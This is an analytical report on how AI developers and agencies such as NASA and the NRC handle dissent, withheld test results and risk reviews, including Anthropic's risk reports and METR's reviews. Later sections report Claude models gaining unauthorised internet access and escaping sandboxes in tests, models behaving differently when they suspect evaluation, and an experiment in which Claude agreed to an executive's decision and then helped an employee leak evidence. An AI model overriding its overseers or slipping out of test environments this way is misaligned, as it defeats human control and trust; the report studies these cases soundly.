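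A developer's safety framework, the policy that describes how it will manage severe risks, could name the tests that the developer will run on every model and promise to publish the results. Readers could then easily spot any missing results in a later system card. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

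These grades assess written promises. A developer could publish more or less than it promises, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is hiding results. Stelling and colleagues also admit that the scoring involves judgement, and that AI companies have had much less time than airlines to develop such practices.

The more useful finding is that the developers' promises are vague. Most developers use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing important steps, including pausing development. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. A missing result is hard to notice if the developer never said which results it would need. Developers could score higher, since a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have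 scored 51 percent.

### Good reasons to withhold

Some test details are dangerous to publish. The questions in a biological weapons test, together with a model's best answers, could help somebody build a weapon, but a developer can usually publish the score without the questions. Bowen and colleagues propose that developers at least disclose whether a model has crossed a danger threshold set in advance. They also want government AI security institutes to have access, under strict security, to models without safeguards, so that somebody outside the company can check.

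Publishing a test's questions can also ruin the test. Developers train their models on text from the internet, so a later model may be trained on the questions and answers and score well from memory. LMArena gives this weakness of fixed tests as a reason for using new prompts from visitors. A developer with a good private test therefore has a strong reason to keep the questions secret, but much less reason to withhold the score or the number of questions.

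Trade secrets are harder to judge from outside. Competitors might learn from a detailed result how a developer trained its model or what it plans to sell next. Smith's lecture models this case by giving publishing a cost, *c*. Suppose everyone knows that Larkfield ran the test, and its results are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. If Larkfield withholds every result below some level *T*, outsiders estimate an unpublished result at *T*/2. At exactly *T*, Larkfield must do equally well by publishing or withholding, so *T* − *c* = *T*/2, and *T* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.1, Larkfield withholds every result below 0.2.

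Even a developer with a genuine trade secret to protect will withhold mostly bad results, because a good result benefits it enough to justify the risk of exposing the secret. An honest company could therefore leave the same gaps in its system card as an evasive one.

Danger and leakage are easier to check as reasons for withholding a score, because they depend on the questions and not on how well the model answered them. If Larkfield says a biology test is too sensitive for it to publish a score, but it advertised its previous model's good score on the same test, the reason is probably an excuse.

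## Structured dissent: group experiments and procedures at NASA and the US nuclear regulator

Some of OpenAI's testers thought the April 2025 update of GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company had no rule for handling objections that its experts could not prove. Structured dissent is a formal procedure for handling such objections, in which employees state a disagreement, the organisation records it, and someone with authority has to answer it. NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, both have such procedures.

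These procedures can help an employee who already disagrees, but they help much less when the facts are scattered among different people, because then nobody may know enough to disagree. Discussion helps with that problem less than most people expect.

### Groups talk about what everybody knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), university students chose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points, four neutral and four bad. B and C each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad. The students read about the candidates alone, noted their preferences, and then met in groups of four to decide.

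In some groups every member read everything. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, and each read a different two. B looked better than he was, because members saw all his good points and few of his bad ones. The four members together still had every fact, so they could have discovered that A was best by sharing what they had read. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. In one version most members leaned towards B, and in another Stasser and Titus tried to split them between B and C.

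| | Everyone read everything | Facts divided, most favour B | Facts divided, B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who preferred A before the discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
| Students who preferred A afterwards | 85% | 20% | 17% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% of 18 | 24% of 21 | 12% of 17 |

When the facts were divided, only 18 percent of the groups chose A, and A lost support during the discussion, even though the experimenters had warned members that others might have different information.

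All seven groups that chose A included at least two members who had favoured him from the start. A random group of four has about a 26 percent chance of including two or more such members if 25 percent of students favour A, and about a 20 percent chance if 21 percent do. The groups therefore did no better than if they had skipped the discussion and picked A whenever at least two members already favoured him.

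Part of the reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each person in a group of four has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know will come up 76 percent of the time, but a fact that only one knows will come up 30 percent of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support the choice they already favour.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups chose the worse option most of the time even when they had a financial incentive to choose well.

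Getting people to mention unshared facts does help. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much unshared information its members discussed, and that repeating shared facts made no difference. A release meeting at Larkfield should therefore begin with each team listing what only it has seen, before anyone gives an opinion. The three teams with one weak signal each will arrive thinking that the model is probably fine, so without this step nobody will dissent.

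### Sincere dissent and the devil's advocate

Stasser and Titus had expected groups split between B and C to share more information and do better, but they didn't. A larger experiment in 2006 had a more encouraging result. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job applicants, again with a hidden profile. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong applicant hardly ever chose the right one. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even when every member initially favoured a wrong applicant, and better still when one member favoured the right one. This result deserves more weight because Stasser and Titus had only 38 groups with divided facts.

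Disagreement probably helps by making people argue for longer and consider more than one side. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) names the intensity and bias of discussion as the two things a group has to get right.

Managers can't order people to disagree sincerely, so some appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters stimulated more and better ideas than any of the three, including an advocate who was known to believe the case he had to argue. People apparently take an argument less seriously when they know somebody was told to make it.

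An assigned critic still seems better than none. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with devil's advocates made better decisions than groups that simply talked. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. The benefit may be smaller when the facts are more thoroughly hidden. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organisations accept and reward "curmudgeons", people who criticise everything by temperament. This is probably better than rotating the role of critic among people who would prefer to go ahead with a launch.

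Most of these experiments used students who worked together only briefly, and real colleagues may do better. In *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, groups of strangers were best at identifying a culprit when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when the clues were divided. However, an engineer who delays a launch may face consequences for years, whereas a student loses nothing by annoying three strangers. The experimenters also made sure there was a best candidate to find, but a launch decision has no known right answer, so the group may never learn that it chose badly.

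### The pictures of Columbia that NASA never took

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not see what damage it had done. The US military had equipment that might have photographed the wing in orbit.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that people at NASA and its contractors tried three times to get such pictures. The requests came from the head of the group that reviewed the launch film, a manager at the main shuttle contractor, and Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard that somebody was approaching the military. She asked colleagues, but not the damage team, who had a requirement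 for the pictures, and had the request stopped when nobody said they did.

The engineers then learned that they needed to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures, which they could hardly do without knowing how bad the damage was. Rocha called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" in an email that he showed to colleagues but never sent. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The investigators concluded that if NASA had discovered the damage early enough, a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible.

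The engineers knew what information they lacked and asked for it, so this was not a hidden profile. Their request failed because Ham was looking for a formal requirement and they had only a worry. The investigators pointed out that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally have required proof that it was safe. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch in 1986 had been in much the same position.

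### Two remedies at NASA

Under NASA's current rules, an employee can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and raise a dissenting opinion. In the third case, the dissenter and the manager write a joint document with the facts they agree on, the points on which they differ, their reasons and their recommendations. They take it to the next level of management. A dissenter who is not satisfied can appeal as far as the NASA Administrator.

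The joint document is the best part of this procedure because the dissenter has to agree to the wording, which prevents a specific warning from being weakened to something like "slightly off" as it moves up the hierarchy. The procedure would also have given Rocha an alternative to sending an angry email to people far above him. But he would still have had to use it within days, against managers who had already refused.

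The other remedy, which the investigators recommended, was an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA set one up and later divided the work among engineering, safety and health authorities. A project manager who wants to depart from a requirement now needs the agreement of someone outside the project. If they disagree, the requirement stands unless a more senior official decides otherwise.

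NASA's leaders can still overrule a dissenter. In June 2006 the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because more foam might come off the tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. The two men did not appeal because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, but that is little evidence that the decision was sound, since shuttles had also returned safely with damaged O-rings. The process had improved since 2003 in that Griffin knew who objected and why when he accepted the risk.

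### A differing opinion at the nuclear regulator, step by step

NRC staff have two formal ways to disagree. Non-concurrence is for a document that is still in draft. A differing professional opinion challenges a position that the agency has already adopted. The NRC (2023) set out the second procedure in a directive, whose deadlines it has since shortened:

1. **Filing.** Any employee or contractor can file, normally after discussing the matter with a manager. The form asks what the agency's position is, what is wrong with it, what will happen if it stays the same, and what the alternatives are. Anonymous filings don't qualify, but a manager can file for someone who wants to keep their name confidential.
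2. **Screening.** A programme manager has ten business days to decide whether the case qualifies, and may try to settle it informally. Old complaints without significant new information don't qualify.
3. **Review.** A panel, normally of three, examines the case. One member comes from a list that the filer may supply, and the chair normally comes from another office. The panel agrees with the filer on a written summary of the issues and has 75 business days to report.
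4. **Decision.** The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally decides, within 30 business days of getting the report. The panel's advice is not binding, but the decision must include reasons in writing.
5. **Appeal.** An employee who is still dissatisfied has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the NRC's top staff official, the executive director for operations. That decision is final. Contractors can't appeal.
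6. **Publication.** The agency posts the closed case on an internal website and keeps the file for 30 years. If the filer wants the public to see it, managers decide whether to release all or part of it.

The fourth step is weak because the head of an office rules on a challenge to that office's own work. The panel partly makes up for this, because if the office head rejects its advice, colleagues can read both the advice and the rejection in the same file.

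The other weakness was slowness. The NRC aimed to finish a case in 135 business days and an appeal in another 77. With the 15 days allowed for filing the appeal, that comes to 227 business days, or about 45 weeks.

### Who uses it, and what they fear

NRC staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The NRC had 2,802 permanent staff when it surveyed them in 2020, so this is at most about one case a year per 280 employees. The rate could be this low because informal conversations settle nearly all disagreements, or because people are afraid to file.

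There is evidence that some NRC staff have been afraid to raise concerns. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains an internal study of reprisal against staff who do so. In a 1994 survey, only 25 percent of employees thought the climate for filing a differing opinion was favourable, and some called filing one "suicidal to your career". The share who thought it was safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015, although it barely changed after 2009.

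Employees were even more wary of using the formal procedures than of speaking up in general. In 2015, about 62 percent said they would be willing to use the procedures and about 15 percent said they would not. Of those who were unwilling, 82 percent feared negative consequences, or roughly one in eight of all employees. About a third of all staff thought using the procedures hurt a person's career.

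It is harder to establish whether they were right. In 2010 the NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, looked into claims that managers had marked down employees for filing non-concurrences. In several cases the filer's rating had dropped in the next appraisal, but the inspector general could not show that the filing was the cause. In the study, many past filers said they believed they had suffered for filing. The agency blacked out the numbers because so few people had filed that the figures might have identified them.

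The study found that its data did not conclusively show a "chilled work environment", where fear of speaking up is widespread. David Lochbaum, the nuclear safety critic whose request got the study released, disagreed in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018). The study supports the more cautious reading, but it also argues that a belief in reprisal does as much harm as actual reprisal, since colleagues will hear about it either way, a view consistent with Morrison and Milliken's.

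In the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020), senior and middle managers rated the dissent procedures well above the agency's average, while non-supervisors rated them significantly below it. Executives who want to know whether staff feel free to disagree should therefore not rely on what other executives tell them.

None of these surveys measured how often dissenters turned out to be right or how often they prevailed. In one recent case, an objection reached the NRC's commissioners and still failed. In a paper on reactor inspections for the commissioners, NRC staff noted that they had considered a non-concurrence about changes to how inspectors screen their findings. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the commissioners approved revisions to the screening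 process, along with a cut of about 38 percent in safety inspection resources. They may have been right to do so, and the staff paper left a record that someone had objected.

### Faster answers

Congress and the White House wanted the NRC to work faster, and outside groups agreed that it was taking too long to handle dissent. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommended scaling the agency's response to the safety significance of each case. In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for handling a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. It also cut its target for non-concurrences, which had historically taken 59 business days, to between 11 and 15.

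Some of this saving should have no downside, because the NRC used to assign dissent reviews on top of people's normal work, and now the reviewers will do nothing else until they finish. Nuclear News reports that non-concurrences took 7.5 business days on average in two pilot cases.

The riskier change is a new tool that ranks each case by safety significance at the start, so that important cases get more resources. Mike King, the executive director for operations, said the agency doesn't want to "spend years resolving an issue if it's not that important". That is sensible, but the disagreement is often about how important the issue is. In 2003 NASA's managers thought of foam damage mainly as a repair job between flights, and a quick ranking by them would have put Rocha's request near the bottom. The filer should therefore be able to challenge the ranking before the review starts.

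### What an AI developer could copy

An AI developer could adopt most of the NRC's procedure cheaply. Filling in the form makes a vague worry more specific, the employee who files it helps choose the reviewers, and someone has to reply in writing. Under the NRC's rules, the two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about missing monitors could have had independent engineers examine the question, and then appealed.

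The procedure would have done little about the agents' message board, because OpenAI's security leaders did not know about it and so could not object to it. A right to dissent does not help people who lack the facts, as most of Stasser and Titus's groups did. A developer also needs to require teams to report what only they have seen.

Slow reviews are a bigger problem for a developer than for a regulator. If Larkfield releases a new version every four weeks, it will have released six more by the time a review of 135 business days ends. Even the NRC's new targets would take up most of a release cycle. Larkfield could split the procedure into two stages. A dissent filed before a launch would delay the launch for two working days while a senior person who doesn't run the product writes an answer. A panel would then take three weeks to examine the case properly, and could order the company to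 withdraw the version.

This works for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, because a company can withdraw such a model much more easily than NASA can recall a shuttle. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. It does not work for a model that anyone can download, because the company can't withdraw the copies people already have. It also fails when the danger comes before launch, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In those cases the full review has to come first, or someone must have the power to stop the activity while it is under way.

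An independent technical authority is harder for AI developers to copy because, unlike NASA, they pay much of their staff in equity. Suppose a Larkfield employee has $2 million in shares and raises an objection that delays a launch and lowers the company's value by 1 percent. The employee loses $20,000, as does every colleague with the same holding, and those colleagues will know who raised the objection. Larkfield could pay cash instead of shares to the people who rule on safety objections. They would still have friends with shares, but they would have no direct financial stake in the launch date.

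Staff at the leading developers seem to disagree with their executives. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* summarises an Axios report of November 2026, based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Rank-and-file researchers and executives were split over how fast AI should develop and whether humans can guarantee control of it. Some staff accused management of putting the race ahead of safety, and some experts thought training of new models should pause.

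Twenty interviews can't show how common these views are, or that executives have lost touch with the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called for the industry to slow down. A dissent procedure can't settle whether a company should be building such models at all, but it could separate that question from narrower ones, such as whether a particular unreleased model is safe for staff to use, which a panel of three engineers could examine in a few weeks. It would also provide a record of how many objections staff filed and how many management rejected. If Larkfield's board learned that management had rejected all 30 objections filed in a year, it would have a good reason to read a few.

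### Leaving quietly

An employee who loses an internal argument can resign and say why, unless a contract prevents it. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The agreement had no end date, and signers could not reveal that it existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

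Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore his signature. He may have signed them without reading them, but a chief executive should know about equity terms that could silence former staff.

Within days, OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promises. That July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to regulators. In October, the company published a policy for raising concerns. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, though it had not tied them to vested equity. It said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety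 concerns.

An organization can have bad contract terms without bad intent. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Use of Anti-gag Clauses* (2024) found that the regulator's nondisclosure agreements with federal employees broke the law, which requires such agreements to preserve employees' right to report wrongdoing. The agency had by then run formal dissent procedures for decades, but presumably different people drafted the agreements.

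Confidentiality is now the harder issue for AI developers. They have real secrets, and a rule against sharing "sensitive information" can cover nearly anything a safety researcher might want to discuss. OpenAI accused the three safety employees it fired in 2026 of mishandling such information.

While a case is open, an NRC employee who has filed a dissent may discuss it in detail with the agency's standing advisory committees, even at public meetings, if they first coordinate with management and don't disclose protected information. An AI developer could similarly name the outside researchers with whom its staff may discuss a safety disagreement and list the few things they must leave out, so that staff know before a conversation whether it could get them fired.

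## Anthropic's risk reports and their internal and outside reviewers

The NRC's dissent procedure begins when an employee objects, and NASA's managers expected engineers to prove that Columbia was unsafe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has instead tried requiring its staff to argue in writing that its models are safe enough. Reviewers inside and outside the company then say where they disagree.

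### A pilot in 2025

Anthropic started with one threat, sabotage, in which a model deliberately makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by spoiling safety research. Anthropic (2025) assessed this risk for Claude Opus 4 in a pilot report finished in October 2025. The company argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, according to METR (2025), which reviewed the report. Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report, because Opus 4 was not capable enough.

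Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote an internal review of the risk report, and METR wrote an outside one. METR could read the full report and a draft of the internal review, send written questions and interview key employees. The internal review was especially useful because it showed METR what Anthropic's staff doubted. METR still had to take many of the company's answers on trust.

Anthropic published the report with both reviews, despite some remaining disagreement. The report's core team largely agreed with the reviews and noted possible improvements in an appendix, but it did "not endorse every concern raised in the two reviews".

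### What the policy requires now

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company rewrote it in February 2026 and made risk reports a regular duty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets out the procedure:

1. **Timing.** Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It covers all released models, along with any internal model that the company thinks poses significantly more risk than earlier ones from misalignment or automated research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of it.
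2. **Drafting.** Anthropic's own experts write the report. They describe each threat, give test results and other evidence about the models, explain the safeguards, and assess the risk that remains. They also say whether the benefits justify it.
3. **Internal review.** Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
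4. **Decision.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report with the feedback and decide whether it is adequate.
5. **Oversight.** They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if it leans heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.
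6. **Publication.** Anthropic may redact the public version for reasons such as legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, but must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees get the unredacted report.

The fifth step lets directors read the objections for themselves, an ability OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. But unlike the NRC's policy, this one doesn't require anyone to answer the objections. The board also normally sees them only after the chief executive has decided.

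The policy requires outside review in only two situations. The first is when the Trust requests it, which the Trust has had the power to do since April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). The second is when a report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and is also too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

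When a review is required, reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. They may criticise the company's conduct as long as they reveal nothing confidential. METR has reviewed parts of several reports, although the policy did not require those reviews.

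### Reporting a breach

Employees who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report this anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one of the recipients must be a director. Anthropic must investigate promptly, record what it finds and protect the employee from retaliation. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures.

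Anthropic's board gets a quarterly update that includes complaints the company could not substantiate. This is a good rule, because a director who sees ten unproven complaints about the same team can ask why. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the number of these complaints.

In March 2026 Anthropic also published a process for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. But if an evaluator thinks a risk is moderate and it is rated low in the report, there is no breach to report. The evaluator can only comment during the internal review, and nobody has to reply.

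### Two disagreements with METR

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) saw five passages of the risk report that the public could not and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests meant to reveal whether a model has harmful tendencies. If those tests miss subtle problems, a clean result is weaker evidence than the report implied.

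Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it. METR examined the versions of 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later one. METR also reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's first full risk report, then updated that review, again because Anthropic was changing the text.

The second disagreement changed less. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold".

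Under the policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In July, Anthropic specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI merely keeps progress from slowing down.

Suppose Larkfield's models used to improve by ten points a year. Good ideas have since become harder to find, so without AI the models would now improve by only five points a year. With AI, they still improve by ten. AI has doubled the speed of research, but Anthropic's wording would not count this doubling. The wording is sensibly meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it could also let a company automate much of its research without crossing the threshold.

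Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR estimated AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again decided that its model had not crossed the threshold, but Mowshowitz disagreed. If METR's suspicion is right, one of the two conditions for compulsory outside review already holds.

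### What neither the authors nor METR knew

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company began looking only after the events at OpenAI.

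The search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic's staff came across them while collecting material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million. That search found no further cases as serious.

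When Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 in February, and when METR examined the argument in March, Anthropic's records already contained a relevant incident that nobody had looked for. METR's involvement eventually helped uncover it, but only because Anthropic had to gather the transcripts.

Rep. Casar's office has asked twice whether anyone at Anthropic or the testing firm Irregular saw unusual activity in these tests before 23 July. In its second letter, the office complained that Anthropic's first reply did not address this, and asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's staff missed the signs or, as at OpenAI, saw them and did nothing.

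In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the higher rating reflected uncertainty, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The change was reasonable, because a company that discovers it has missed something for months should be less sure of its other findings.

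The report also disclosed the 133 million unfiltered chats and an episode in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad, but hadn't expected Anthropic to volunteer all of them.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the problem of suspected tests

Anthropic kept the misalignment rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2, which is available to approved organisations. Fable 5.2, the public version, uses the same underlying model with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

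The system card builds on the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, which has these main grounds:

- Its models probably can't carry out harmful plans without leaving visible signs.
- The misbehaviour that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.
- A severe fault that appears in many situations would probably have shown up in testing.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from most remaining faults.

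Newer tests support the rating. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to break out of a restricted environment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened environment, the model used outside files or credentials in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

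Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested, which makes it difficult to evaluate. Anthropic looked for this suspicion in the model's internal activity during automated audits, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results. The suspicion appeared to influence something the model did in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, in a test by the institute, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

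In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it suspects it is being tested. If a developer runs 1,000 tests on such a model and sees no misbehaviour, the developer can learn about its behaviour in real use only from the tests in which the model had no such suspicion.

| Share of tests in which the model suspects a test | Tests that are informative | Highest misbehaviour rate that Larkfield can't rule out (95% confidence) |
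|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 43% | 570 | 0.5% |
| 96% | 40 | 7.2% |

The last row is probably much too pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it normally would. Anthropic asks Claude to do this in its published guidance. But cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how suspicion changes the model's behaviour, so readers don't know how far to discount the results.

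This problem differs from organisational ignorance because nobody at Anthropic has the missing fact, so better reporting lines wouldn't reveal it. The company can test honestly and publish everything and still not know it. Evidence from real work is more useful here, and Mowshowitz sees value in trial use by Anthropic's own staff if the company monitors it properly.

### Claude as a dissenter

AI systems may themselves become a source of dissent. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the name Atlas and a job as an assistant in a fictional safety team at Anthropic. It had access to staff messages and research files, and its instructions included doing "the right thing, even when it's hard".

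The researchers led Claude to discover conflicting results in a safety test of an upcoming model. Claude told the team and then emailed a simulated version of Dario Amodei, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Claude answered that it respected his decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny and helped her leak it.

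Anthropic called this "clear misaligned behaviour" in its post about the research. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, was worried that Claude felt able to override human decisions, even for ethical reasons. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, objected that researchers can design such scenarios to get a particular outcome, and that Anthropic has an incentive to make AI look dangerous. He is right that a staged case can't show how often Claude would do this in a real workplace, but it does show that Claude is capable of it.

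There is a good case for letting an AI object. A conscientious employee would also take Claude's first two steps, telling the team and emailing the chief executive. An AI that reads every team's messages could connect Larkfield's three weak signals, and it has no shares or career to lose.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft August report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and began with a disclosure of the model's conflict of interest. According to Mowshowitz, the review also included a concern that Anthropic's training might be improving its models' results on alignment tests without making the models better aligned.

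But the reviewer is a model that Anthropic trained. A model with hidden harmful goals would be a poor judge of whether such goals exist, and several Claude models may share the same blind spot, so their agreement could be little better evidence than one model's opinion. In the experiment, Claude told the simulated chief executive that the decision was his and then worked against it. Employees who expect an assistant to leak their messages will stop writing things down, which would leave the company knowing less. Lynch also asks who is accountable for a leak that an AI encouraged. By contrast, an NRC employee who files a dissent can be held accountable for it.

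The best arrangement would let an AI object but not act on its objection. Larkfield could allow its model to send a concern to a named director, require a person to answer in writing, and block the model from contacting outsiders. Larkfield would also have to check that training the model not to leak hadn't taught it to keep quiet.

### Who chooses the reviewers and changes the rules

Anthropic selects its outside reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval. The policy excludes organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic and people with close personal ties to its staff. Under the policy, a reviewer's success should also not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. These rules address financial dependence better than dependence on access, since METR relies on invitations from Anthropic, as it does from OpenAI.

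The terms of METR's reviews have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their "relatively lightweight" *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions, but a reviewer who knows about a veto has a reason to be gentle. For the November review, Anthropic supplied extensive private data. Anthropic could still redact material, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, much as in METR's agreement with OpenAI.

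The Trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time. Management would have to accept a review that the Trust requested.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the reports are valuable for transparency but "still largely rely on self-reporting". Its greater concern is that other developers will treat the February rewrite of the policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

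Anthropic replies in the policy that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI partly accepts this, judging it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. Anthropic's reply is a reasonable defence of not promising to pause alone, but it doesn't explain the July decision to stop guaranteeing all regular-clearance staff access to the unredacted report. Anthropic justified that decision by citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

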